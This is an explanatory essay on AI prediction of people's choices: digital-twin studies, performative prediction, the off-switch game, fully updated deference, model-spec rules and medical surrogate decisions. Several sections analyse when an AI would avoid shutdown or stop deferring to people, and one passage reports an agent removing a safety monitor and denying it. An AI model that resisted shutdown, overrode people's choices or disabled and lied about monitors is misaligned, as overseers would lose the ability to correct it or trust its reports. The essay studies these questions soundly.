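The revised study also reports the best overall accuracy so far. Park and colleagues replaced the older model with Claude Opus 5.5 and removed 27 survey questions that largely repeated the interview. Twins built from interviews and survey answers matched 72.8% of people's answers to the remaining questions, compared with 60.4% for twins built from demographics. People matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time, so the new twins score about 92% by the original measure. A smaller model that the researchers trained on the participants' responses reached 75.2%.

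They also retested the distortions that Peng and colleagues had found. A demographic twin's answers still matched those of a model with no personal data more often (75% of the time) than those of its own person (61%). Twins with additional data matched their person 73% of the time and the generic model 64%. Across eight measures of distortion, the additional data typically closed about half the gap between the demographic twins and real people.

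Hyper-rationality did not improve. In the money games, none of the twins built by prompting Opus 5.5 did better than a rule that predicts the average choice for everybody. More personal data made the twins slightly worse at telling players apart. The researchers suggest that interviews show how people see themselves, which may be a poor guide to what they do when money is at stake.

Three of the study's authors founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth owns shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but made the revisions afterwards.

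Two differences between the studies explain why Peng and colleagues found so little benefit from personal data when Park and colleagues found so much. First, Peng and colleagues gave their demographic twins 14 facts, including religion, income and party, which left less for the full profile to add than in the other study, where the twins had about five. Second, Park and colleagues used questions from the General Social Survey, which covers settled attitudes, and people's interviews and other survey answers reveal a good deal about those. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews directly stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. Many of Peng and colleagues' questions concerned situations the participants had never faced.

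A better model might not help much with unfamiliar questions. Peng and colleagues tried several newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none clearly beat GPT-4.1. They also trained an ordinary statistical model on the full profiles of up to 650 people and their answers to each new question, then used it to predict everyone else's answers. The correlation between its predictions and the actual answers stayed below 0.29. This suggests that 500 answers from a person contain only limited information about what they will say on a new subject.

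*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) compared ways of turning the same people's past answers into predictions. No method that read a person's entire record did detectably better than a short summary of the evidence relevant to each task. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could infer people's personalities from their writing. It found that many predictions stayed close to what a model would guess about anybody. GPT-4 did better for some traits, which the paper treats as a limited exception.

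The district's AI would work from old ballots, angry letters and parking fines, which are messier data than any of these studies used. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) notes that published research had lacked twins built from the mixed records companies already hold, such as loyalty schemes and repeated customer surveys. A two-hour interview with every resident would probably help, but each interview would take about as long as voting on a dozen proposals, and some of the answers would soon be out of date.

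### Right about the total and wrong about the people

An AI may not need to predict individuals well to predict the result of a vote. Suppose 560 residents would vote for the square and 440 against, and the AI gets one resident in four wrong on each side. It correctly predicts 420 of the supporters and mistakes 110 opponents for supporters, so it forecasts 530 votes in favour. It therefore predicts the correct result despite being wrong about 250 residents.

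A system can also predict most people correctly and still get the group's decision wrong. Suppose 460 residents would support letting software allocate allotments and 540 would oppose it. The AI predicts every supporter correctly but mistakes one opponent in ten for a supporter, perhaps because, like the twins, it is biased in favour of algorithms. Its predictions are correct for nearly 95% of residents, but it forecasts 514 votes in favour and the proposal passes, although a majority would have voted against it.

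Errors add up instead of cancelling out when they lean the same way. Most of the distortions that Peng and colleagues describe do this, because all the twins run on the same underlying model. Adding more residents would not help, since their twins would share the bias.

Some systems are designed to predict only group totals. In *Prompts to Proxies*, Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025) had a language model invent varied characters, none of whom corresponds to a real respondent. They weighted the characters so that the group's combined answers matched published survey results, then used the weighted group to predict results for other questions in the same survey. A district could use such a system to forecast its votes fairly well, but the system would make no prediction about the plumber. He could affect the forecast only by answering a new survey and changing the results that the weights have to match.

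Predicting totals is also harder for some questions than for others. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns tested several ways of building synthetic survey samples. One came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but was off by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. They work with Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in the result. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the model's training data included a lot about Trump's popularity but nothing about the subject of a new poll. Pollsters rarely ask about the parking behind a library, so a forecast for the square could be just as far off. With 56% of residents in support, an error of 12.8 points would make the forecast useless.

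Smith also found that synthetic respondents exaggerate the differences between social groups and make some opinions look almost universal. In the district, a mild preference for the square among young residents could appear almost unanimous. Readers of the forecast would then misjudge how divided the residents were, even if the total was right.

### When nobody records the choice

All these researchers could calculate an error because a real person had answered the same question. The district's AI can make the same comparison as long as the district votes. Once the AI sends in the builders without a vote, it can't check its forecast that the plumber would say no, because the plumber never voted.

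Asking him afterwards doesn't show how he would have voted on 1 May, because what has happened since may have changed his view. By June he has either found somewhere else to park or spent a month driving around looking for a space, and he may have got to know the man who sells cheese. His opinion of the finished square is still useful.

Complaints are a poor substitute too. Suppose the AI allows a veto, and 440 residents would have voted against the square but only 30 of them object. If the AI counts silence as agreement, it will record 97% of the district as satisfied. If the objection form were harder to find, fewer people would object and the figure would be higher.

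The data also get older. A model trained on the last ten years of votes describes people who had ten years of practice voting on local matters. Five years later, some of them have moved away, others have had children, and newcomers have no voting records. If the AI records its own forecasts as votes, the problem gets worse because later models are trained on those forecasts. If it wrongly predicts that the plumber would vote no, that vote becomes part of his record and makes the next model more likely to predict another no.

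Errors of this kind would be hard for the person concerned to notice. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) told language models that a user relied on them for every decision, then had them choose between pairs of hotel rooms. From 240 such choices, they calculated how much each model would in effect pay for things like a harbour view. The amounts were generally higher than those from an earlier study of hotel guests in Hong Kong. Giving the models examples of the user's past choices raised or lowered the amounts.

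The researchers did not compare the models' choices with those of particular users, so the results don't show that any user would have been unhappy. But a traveller whose assistant books a slightly more expensive room each time would have trouble finding out whether she would have chosen the cheaper one, because she sees only a pleasant room and a plausible bill.

To keep measuring accuracy, the district could ask 50 randomly chosen residents how they would vote before acting on each proposal, without telling them the forecast. That would produce 5,000 answers a year, about five per resident, instead of 100,000. The AI could compare each answer with its forecast for that person and check whether its errors leaned one way or grew over time. It would have to allow for people's inconsistency, since some residents whose answers didn't match the forecast might have answered differently a fortnight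 later.

### Predictions that change what they predict

So far, the residents' preferences have changed for reasons unrelated to the AI. But a system that acts on its forecasts also changes the place where people live, which can change what they want. In a 2020 paper, Juan Perdomo and colleagues called it performative prediction when using a prediction changes the outcomes it is meant to predict.

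In ordinary machine learning, a model has adjustable settings, which researchers write as θ. Training looks for the settings with the smallest average error:

R(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D

Here z is one piece of data, such as a resident and how she votes. D is the population that the data come from, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction, and E means the average. This formula assumes that the residents are the same whichever model the district uses. Perdomo and colleagues dropped that assumption:

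PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

The population is now D(θ), the people as they are after the model is deployed. Because θ appears in two places, a model can achieve a low error either by predicting the residents better or by changing them to fit its predictions, and both count equally in the formula.

Suppose the district has never had a street market, and a poll finds that 70% of residents want more of them. Each year the AI forecasts this percentage and spends the same percentage of the events budget on markets. The residents enjoy the first few and then begin to tire of the noise. For every ten points of the budget that go to markets, the share of residents who want more falls by five points:

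share who want more = 70 − 0.5 × forecast

In one version of the district, the AI polls the residents at the end of each year and uses the result as its next forecast. In the other, it stops polling after the first survey.

| Year | Forecast with yearly polls | Residents who want more | Forecast without polls | Residents who want more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 35% | 70% | 35% |
| 2 | 35% | 52.5% | 70% | 35% |
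| 3 | 52.5% | 43.8% | 70% | 35% |
| 4 | 43.8% | 48.1% | 70% | 35% |

With yearly polls, the forecast overshoots and then settles at about 46.7%. When the AI spends according to that forecast, 46.7% of residents want more. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best available model for the population that its use produces. They proved that repeated retraining converges on such a model if people react weakly enough to the model. In this example, opinion has to move by less than one point for each point of the budget. If it moved by more, the forecasts would swing more widely each year.

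Without polls, the AI's forecast is off by 35 points every year, and the AI cannot detect the error because the forecast still matches the only survey it has. The residents get twice as many markets as they would ask for. The guarantee about retraining does not apply here because it depends on collecting new data after each change.

Stability shows only that the forecasts now match what the residents want. The residents may still not be getting what they wanted at the start. If people came to love whatever the AI provided, its forecasts would also be stable, and a yearly poll would confirm them.

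### People who think an AI has predicted them

People may also react to a forecast just because they know it exists. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, by Aoi Naito and Hirokazu Shirado, reports four experiments that tested this on 1,305 participants with a small-stakes version of Newcomb's problem. Box A held $1, box B held either $3 or nothing, and the predictor was supposedly an AI. The researchers told participants nothing about its accuracy.

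In the first experiment, 41 of 100 people took only box B when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had supposedly filled the box. The difference was larger in the second experiment, which had 601 people. About 15% took only box B when the mechanism was random, compared with 45% when it was an AI. Among people who had first chatted with an AI playing a psychological profiler, the figure was 42%, so the conversation did not raise it.

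Anyone who takes only box B gives up a guaranteed dollar. Naito and Shirado calculate that people in the AI groups therefore earned between 10.7% less (if box B was always full) and 42.9% less (if it was always empty) than if they had all taken both boxes.

Some of these people might have been following evidential decision theory, which, with these prizes, favours taking only box B if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. In the second experiment, participants in the AI groups estimated the AI's accuracy at about 62% or 63% on average, slightly below that threshold. Those who took one box did not have significantly more confidence in the AI's accuracy than those who took two, so this confidence can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that people also differ in how closely they tie their actions to what they expected themselves to do.

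The third experiment replaced the boxes with imaginary everyday decisions. In one, a company had already decided whether to offer the participant a job, and had made the offer only if it predicted that they would not interview elsewhere. Across three such stories, participants passed up the extra option, such as the other interview, 10.6% of the time when there was no prediction, 26.7% when an AI had made one, and 36.6% when a human expert had. An AI's prediction therefore affected choices less than a human expert's in these stories, though an AI can make predictions about far more people.

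In the fourth experiment, 201 people played the box game five times and saw the result after each round. The AI always predicted that half of them would take only box B and that the other half would take both boxes. The share taking only box B stayed about the same in the first group but fell in the second, reaching 30.6% in the last round. Over the five rounds, the proportion of choices that matched the prediction rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. The AI appeared to become more accurate, but only the participants' choices had changed.

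Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, but at least part of it has a simpler explanation. When the AI always predicted two boxes, box B was always empty, so people who chose only that box earned nothing. They could have learned to take the dollar in the same way if a faulty machine had left box B empty every time. The fourth experiment had no group with a random mechanism, so it can't separate this learning from the effect of believing in a prediction. To show that some effect of the AI remained at the end, the researchers compared the 30.6% with the 15.3% who took only box B under a random mechanism in the second experiment, but those people had played only once.

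These experiments measured how people behave when they believe in a predictor, but no AI actually predicted anything. They can't show what would happen to people who lived with a predictor that was usually right. The games lasted minutes, and the bonus was never more than $4. The prediction also determined the prize, which gave participants a reason to care about matching it, whereas a resident who learns that the AI expects her to vote for the square gains nothing by matching the prediction. Participants rarely said they chose an option because they liked it better. The experiments show that a supposed prediction changed people's choices, but they don't show people's preferences changing the way the residents' did after living with the markets.

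## Does a system that can predict our answer still have a reason to ask?

So far the district has decided whether its AI asks the residents anything before acting. A more capable AI with more freedom might make that decision itself. If it aims to do what is good for the residents and can already predict their answers, does it gain anything by waiting to hear them?

Researchers have mostly studied a version of this question with higher stakes, in which people can say no by switching the AI off. An AI with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent that, because it can't reach its goal once it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017), Russell and three co-authors looked for a kind of AI that would have a reason to leave the switch alone.

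### The off-switch game

The AI in the game has no fixed goal. It tries to do whatever is best for a person by that person's own standards, but it is unsure what those standards are. Let U stand for how much better off the district's residents would be with the market square, by their own standards. U is negative if the square would make them worse off. The AI has three options.

1. It builds the square, which is worth U.
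2. It switches itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It proposes the square and waits. The residents either let it go ahead, which is worth U, or switch it off, which is worth 0.

Assume that the residents know what they want and act on it. They let the AI go ahead if U is positive and switch it off if U is negative. Waiting is then worth U or 0, whichever is larger, written max(U, 0). The AI doesn't know U, so it has to compare averages over all the values it considers possible:

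building = E[U]

switching off = 0

asking = E[max(U, 0)]

Without asking, the best it can do is the larger of the first two. So the gain from asking is

gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This can't be negative. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0.

Suppose the square is worth +10 if the residents want it and −20 if they don't, because nobody can put back the hundred-year-old tree. The AI estimates a 70% chance that they want it. Building without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Asking first is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Asking adds 6, which is the 30% chance that the residents would refuse times the loss of 20 that their refusal would prevent.

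The calculation works only if the residents' answer depends on what the square is worth to them. Lightning could also knock out the AI, but it would do so whether or not the square was a good idea, so the AI would learn nothing by waiting for a storm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an AI also gains nothing by waiting for people if it models them as a random event that sometimes cuts the power. To gain from waiting, it has to treat a refusal as evidence that it has misjudged what they want.

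### Better predictions, fewer questions

As the AI collects more records, it may become more confident that the residents want the square. The table shows what each option is worth at different levels of confidence, using the same values of +10 and −20. The last column subtracts 0.5 for the trouble of asking.

| Chance that the residents want the square | Building | Asking, if free | Asking, at a cost of 0.5 |
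|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | 7 | 6.5 |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 0.975 | 9.25 | 9.75 | 9.25 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

When asking is free, it is never a mistake, but the gain falls from 6 to 0.2 as the AI's confidence rises from 70% to 99%. If asking lowers the payoff by 0.5, the AI does better to build without asking once its confidence passes 97.5%. The original game leaves out any such loss, and its main results hold only if human feedback is free, as Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) note in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. Feedback isn't free in the district, where voting on everything takes each resident about 17 hours a year.

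The AI can also lose its reason to ask while it is still very unsure what the square is worth. If U might be 5 or 50, the residents will approve either way, so the AI learns nothing from their approval. Asking helps only when the AI is unsure of the answer, so an AI that could predict votes perfectly would have no reason to hold them, even if it had little idea why people voted as they did.

The value of asking also depends on how much the AI stands to lose by being wrong. If there is a 1% chance of a refusal, asking gains 1% of the loss that a refusal would prevent, which is 0.2 for a loss of 20 and 20 for a loss of 2,000. An AI that followed this rule would keep asking about demolishing the library long after it had stopped asking about benches, which is roughly how a sensible assistant behaves.

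But the AI has to use its own estimates in this calculation. If it puts the chance at 99% when the records justify only 70%, it will build the square without asking, because it expects asking to gain only 0.2 when the gain would be 6. It therefore fails to ask because of a mistake that asking would have revealed. The digital twins in earlier studies made errors that leaned in the same direction, and an AI that relied on them could easily be this overconfident about a proposal to let software allocate allotments.

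Making the AI permanently unsure of itself would not solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated an AI designed with more doubt than the evidence justified. It had a stronger incentive to wait but was less useful, because it ignored good evidence about what its user wanted. The same increase in its incentive to wait reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

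### When people might give the wrong answer

An AI has less reason to ask people if it expects them to answer badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because it is clear what the car should do and the toddler is unlikely to press the switch for a good reason.

Most adults fall somewhere between the toddler and a perfect judge of their own interests. To represent them, the researchers modelled a person who sometimes makes the wrong decision, mostly when little is at stake. If the AI's beliefs about U form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from asking becomes

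gain = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the chance that the person lets the AI go ahead when the action is worth U, and π′(U) is how quickly that chance rises as U increases. Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the AI's best guess. The first part of the formula is the benefit of consulting someone whose answers reflect what is good for them. The second part is what the AI would lose if the person overruled it at random.

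Better prediction reduces σ², the AI's uncertainty, which shrinks the first part towards zero. The second part remains as long as the person might overrule the AI by mistake. A sufficiently confident AI therefore does worse by asking a fallible person, even if asking is free.

The plumber is a fallible person in this sense. He would vote against the square because he thinks the car park is always full, but the AI has seen ticket records that show it isn't. If the AI's goal is to produce the result he would be happiest with, his mistake is a reason not to ask him. But the AI has to count his vote if its goal is to carry out what the residents decide, because he is entitled to vote no for a bad reason. The off-switch game uses the first kind of goal, so a person's decision matters only as evidence.

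Even a very small risk of a wrong answer can remove a system's reason to ask. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant, Rob, that might book a hotel for Alice. By Rob's estimate, the booking is equally likely to be worth any value from −10 to 90 to her, so there is a 90% chance that she would like the hotel. The booking is worth 45 to her on average if she would like it, and −5 if she wouldn't.

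- Booking without asking is worth 0.9 × 45 − 0.1 × 5 = 40.
- Asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, if her answer is always right.
- If there is a probability ε that her answer is the opposite of what she really wants, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε.

Asking is therefore worse than booking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. Alice's answer could mislead Rob if he mishears her, or if she is lying to him or to herself. When Park and colleagues repeated their survey after two weeks, people changed about one answer in five. Not all of those answers were misleading, since people change their minds, but an AI would probably estimate that more than 1.2% were.

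Neth also shows that asking people is different from deferring to them. If Rob could hear Alice's answer and then do as it liked, it would never expect to lose by listening. But with a 2% risk of a misleading answer, Rob would book the hotel even if she said no. After hearing no, Rob would put the chance that she wanted the hotel at only about 16%, but the booking would be worth 45 on average if she did and leave her only 5 worse off if she didn't, so Rob would still expect booking to be better than doing nothing. A district whose AI reasoned like this might hold votes for years before it voted against something and found that the AI treated its votes only as evidence of what people wanted.

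An AI might choose not to ask even if it expects truthful answers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem of the statistician I. J. Good, which says that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Neth points out that Good's theorem assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may decline free information because it could be misleading. Correct updating also takes so much computation that a real system could only approximate it.

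Designers don't know how to write down everything people value. The game seemed to avoid this problem, because an AI unsure of what people value would let them correct it. Neth's most damaging point is that once the AI allows for misleading answers, whether it defers depends on its initial beliefs about what people want, and writing down the right beliefs may be as hard as writing down the right goal.

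### The problem of fully updated deference

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the AI can learn what the person wants only by waiting to see whether they press the switch. The researchers also noted that an AI with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needed from those sources and then decide for itself. The same problem could arise with the district's AI, which can learn from ballots, letters and parking fines.

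*Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, develops this into a general objection. It starts with an AI that thinks people have one of three goals, each equally likely. In the district, these might be a town centre that is good for trade, one that is quiet, and one that is easy to park in. The AI begins to build for trade, and the residents march on the town hall to switch it off. The AI concludes that they don't want trade and that quiet and parking are still equally likely.

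Suppose the residents want either quiet or parking, and a plan scores 100 if it fully achieves the one they want and 0 if it pursues the other. The residents would run the town centre less efficiently than the AI, but they know which one they want.

| What the AI could do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Continue to build for trade | 0 |
| Switch to quiet | 50 |
| Switch to parking | 50 |
| Compromise between quiet and parking | 55 |
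| Shut down and let the residents take over | 70 |
| Avoid shutdown, find out which they want, then build it | 95 |

Without the last option, the AI would let the residents switch it off. Arbital stresses that this can be true even if the AI considers people much less competent than itself, because they would at least be working towards the right goal. The more possible goals there are, the more valuable their knowledge of the right one is. But the last option scores higher than shutting down because it combines the residents' knowledge with the AI's efficiency.

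If the AI can foresee that it will eventually know enough to do without the residents, it has a reason to stop them from switching it off even before it has finished learning.

Arbital explains why designers can't keep an AI deferring to people by making it believe that it can never learn their goals by watching them. The AI defers only because it thinks that people will act on knowledge it lacks. If their actions reflect that knowledge, the AI can learn it by watching them, and if they don't, the AI has no reason to let them take over.

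None of this would matter if the AI ended up with the right idea of what people want. It would then build the quiet town centre the residents hoped for, and do it better than they could. The worry on Arbital is that every learning rule anyone knows how to write down would leave the AI with the wrong conclusion even after it had seen all the evidence. An AI confident in such a conclusion would resist correction just as an AI with a fixed bad goal would, and it would also resist changes to its learning rule.

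Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that fills the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is uncertain only about what that colour is. People trying to shut it down point out that it will never be sure of the colour without them. So it asks them, they say red, and it kills everyone and makes red paperclips. The AI asked a question and acted on the answer, but only about the one thing its designers had left open.

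### Is the fault in the deference or in the model?

In the same article, Russell replied to Yudkowsky, whose institute, MIRI, had raised the objection. Russell argued that an AI could become certain of something so bad only if its designers had ruled out the truth at the start. The AI in the paperclip story assigns zero probability to people not wanting paperclips. An AI that started without ruling anything out would gradually learn what people value, and would act cautiously and ask permission while unsure. On this view, the AI in the paperclip story fails because it has a bad model of people, and the reasoning about when to defer is sound.

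So an AI with good reason to be certain doesn't need correcting. Russell says such an AI would be indifferent between acting and asking, since it would already know what people would decide. He thinks a small error would also be harmless. If the AI's idea of what people want were off by 0.1%, people would still get at least 99.9% of the benefit, probably far more than they could achieve by themselves.

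Russell also questions the sixth option. Avoiding shutdown and continuing to observe is itself an action, which might use up scarce resources or get in people's way. Unless this action is guaranteed to be harmless, an AI that is unsure about people's wishes should ask whether they mind.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI will stop looking for evidence when it no longer expects the search to be worth the trouble, which may be long before it is certain. It will then act on its average estimate of what people want. He expects that, under any rule anyone can currently state, this average would be so far from human values that pursuing it would destroy everything people care about. He agreed that a rule for learning human values is probably much simpler than a full description of them, so searching for one is progress. But if designers got the rule slightly wrong, the AI would not let them fix it.

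Astral Codex Ten concludes that Yudkowsky is right if an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nothing would correct, and that Russell is right otherwise. That seems fair, but an AI that was certain of its model would decline to be corrected, and give the same explanation, whether it was right or wrong. The people holding the switch could tell which only with evidence that didn't come from the AI, such as residents' votes that it hadn't influenced. Yudkowsky adds that even with a perfect learning rule, people couldn't correct the AI, though they would never want to.

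Even an AI that is certain of people's preferences may still need an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a person may know a fact about the world that the AI lacks. Suppose the AI knows exactly how much each resident likes markets, but only a retired builder remembers the old mine shaft under the car park. Asking him would still be worthwhile, even though the AI already understands his preferences.

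### When each side knows something the other doesn't

Garber and colleagues studied what happens when information is split in this way. In one of their examples, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer has either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant writes some code, which is suitable for either the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

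| | Old-style code | New-style code |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. Suppose the assistant always asks. A user with version 1.0 can't see what kind of code it is, so running it is worth −1 to her on average, and she refuses. With version 2.0, running it is worth +2 on average, and she agrees. Over both versions, always asking is worth an average of 1.

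The pair can do better if the assistant runs old-style code immediately and asks only about new-style code. Old-style code is then worth 1 on average. When the assistant asks, the user knows the code must be new-style, so she agrees if she has version 2.0, which earns +5, and refuses otherwise. New-style code is therefore worth 2.5 on average, and the whole plan is worth 1.75. The assistant skips some questions even though the user is perfectly rational and they both want the same thing.

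The researchers also proved two results about the extremes. If the person knows everything relevant that the AI knows, the AI can always leave the decision to them without losing anything. If the AI knows everything relevant that the person knows, it never needs to ask. The same is true if one side can tell the other everything it has seen. A district that gives its AI every ballot, letter and parking fine is moving towards the point where the AI never needs to ask, while an AI that explains everything it has found to the residents is moving them towards the point where they can safely decide everything.

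Between these extremes, giving the user more information can lead the assistant to defer to her less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the user at first saw only the first digit of her version number, and the best plan was for the assistant to always ask. When she could see the whole number, the best plan was for it to ask about only one of the two kinds of code, and the value of the best plan rose from 1 to about 1.33. So giving residents better information wouldn't necessarily make the AI consult them more.

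Garber and colleagues argue that the missing questions may still matter, even though the best plan is by definition best for the user, because the numbers in the table may leave out some of what people care about. For example, the +3 and −1 don't account for whether the user minds having an assistant that runs code without her permission.

### What developers tell present systems to do

Today's language models don't obviously work like the agents in these games. Neth notes that nothing in the models' architecture clearly corresponds to a rule for maximising expected utility. Whether they ask depends heavily on how their developers train them, and the developers publish documents describing their aims.

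These documents increasingly expect models to infer what people want. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that the new constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 was a move away from training them to follow a simple list of rules. In October, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how its GPT models should behave. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it made the change because models need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

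The new Spec limits what a model may do with such inferences. According to the Spec, a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" would undermine human agency (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). In the Spec's example, a user is about to send an angry email and may regret it. GPT can mention this and help the user think it over, but even if it expects the user to eventually decide against sending the email, it should not act as if the user had already decided. In the terms used for the district, the model can estimate an extrapolated choice and tell the person about it, but it still has to wait for the actual choice.

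According to Mowshowitz, the Spec tells GPT to check with people when they might not endorse their own request on reflection, or when a new opportunity comes up that they might want. It should also ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative where needed. The German trade publication KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes further rules on using what a model remembers about someone:

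- GPT should not treat a single request as a lasting preference unless the user says that it is one.
- It should distinguish what the user said from what it worked out for itself.
- A preference it has inferred must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority.
- It should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear, sensitive or expensive.

One example is an agent that pays bills automatically but asks first if the payee's bank details have changed. The off-switch game would lead to much the same policy. Suppose each bill is for £400, and fraud affects one in 10,000 ordinary bills but one in 20 of those with changed bank details. Asking would save an average of 4p on an ordinary bill, which isn't worth anyone's time, but £20 on a bill with changed details.

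The rule about the angry email is different because it applies even when the model is confident about what the user would choose. Even if GPT could predict with 99.9% accuracy that the user would decide not to send the email, the prediction would not count as the user's decision. Unlike the AI in the off-switch game, which waits for people because they know something it doesn't, an AI following this rule waits because the decision belongs to them, and that reason does not get weaker as predictions improve.

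But a written rule is only useful if the model follows it. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Mowshowitz, who otherwise considers the Spec solid, complains that many of its new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model how to handle difficult cases. An agent should clearly check a changed bank account, but it is harder to say whether it should check the fifth small purchase of the week when the user approved the first four.

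### Letting another model say yes

Developers could also automate the approval itself. Suppose a programmer uses a coding agent that asks her before it runs each command. It runs 1,000 commands a week, and if she read them all carefully she would refuse ten. To save her time, her company installs a classifier, a second model that approves or blocks each command by predicting what she would say. (Approval-directed agents, which do whatever they expect an overseer to approve of, would build this kind of prediction into the agent.)

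Suppose the classifier blocks eight of the ten commands she would refuse and ten of the 990 she would allow. It agrees with her 98.8% of the time. A classifier that approved every command would agree with her 99% of the time but block none of the commands she would refuse. As with the district's proposals, overall accuracy is not very informative, so the company needs to know both error rates.

We also need to know how well the programmer does without the classifier. After the first hundred requests she may be clicking yes without reading, and if she then catches only two of the ten bad commands, the classifier is a better guide to her careful decisions than her own clicks. The Spec's rule about decisions helps little here, because she does make an actual choice each time, even though it has become almost meaningless. She might reasonably prefer to make five careful choices a week and leave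 the rest to the classifier.

But the classifier can miss things that she would notice even when tired. If she decided over lunch to keep the old database and hasn't told the agent, the classifier will approve a command to delete it. If the company built the classifier from the same model as the agent, both may misread her instructions in the same way, and the classifier would then approve the agent's mistake.

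The most dangerous inference an agent can make about permission is that it may interfere with the people or systems that check on it. In October 2026, OpenAI described cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission they had not received. In one of them, Constantin reports, the agent removed a safety monitor and then denied it. If an agent wrongly assumes it may delete a file, someone may notice that the file is missing, but wrongly switching off a monitor also removes one of the ways people could discover the mistake.

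## What has medicine learned from deciding as a patient would have decided?

Doctors have long had to act on predicted choices because some patients can't decide for themselves. Between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack decision-making capacity when a key treatment decision is due, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026). A stroke, head injury, delirium or dementia can leave them unable to understand the options, weigh them or communicate an answer.

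Somebody else, usually a relative, then has to decide. Doctors call this person a surrogate. In many countries, the surrogate is supposed to decide as the patient would have decided, not according to what she would want for herself or even what she thinks is best for the patient. This standard is known as substituted judgment. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, divide it into the factual question of what the patient would choose in the present circumstances if he had the capacity, and the moral claim that other people ought to act on the answer.

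Doctors need to consider what a patient would have chosen because they often can't identify the best treatment from medical knowledge alone. A ventilator might give someone six more months of life but leave him unable to speak. One patient would accept the ventilator and another would refuse it, and a doctor can't tell from medical expertise which choice a particular patient would make.

Funer and Hempeler describe a widely accepted order in which to look for an answer.

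1. A patient who has capacity decides for himself.
2. If he has lost it, others follow what he said beforehand, ideally in an advance directive, a document in which people give instructions for a time when they can't decide.
3. If he left no instructions, the surrogate works out what he would probably want from his values, his past choices and things he said on related subjects.
4. If nobody knows anything about his values, or he never had capacity, the surrogate does what is best for him.

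In the United States, the Quinlan and Cruzan court cases helped secure the right to refuse life-sustaining treatment in advance (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*). But many people never write a directive, and those who do often leave vague instructions or fail to foresee what happens to them. Surrogates therefore often have to take the third step and predict what the patient would have chosen.

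### How well relatives predict

Because an unconscious patient can't say what he would want, researchers test surrogates using imaginary illnesses. They ask someone who is able to decide which treatments he would want, and separately ask his surrogate to predict his answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006), the standard review of this research, combined 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or when the two had discussed his wishes beforehand.

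Surrogates' 68% accuracy is better than the 50% expected from a coin toss on a yes-or-no question, although *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes surrogates as no more reliable than chance. But Lamanna and Byrne (2018), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Augment Medical Decision Making?*, cite studies in which assuming that each patient wanted what most patients wanted was as accurate as asking a surrogate.

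Suppose 68 of 100 patients would refuse the ventilator. A hospital that withheld it from all of them would match the surrogates' 68 percent accuracy without knowing anything about them, and it would be wrong about all 32 patients who would have wanted it. A daughter ought to do better than this for her own father, but according to Lamanna and Byrne, surrogates who get it wrong typically project their own wishes onto the patient.

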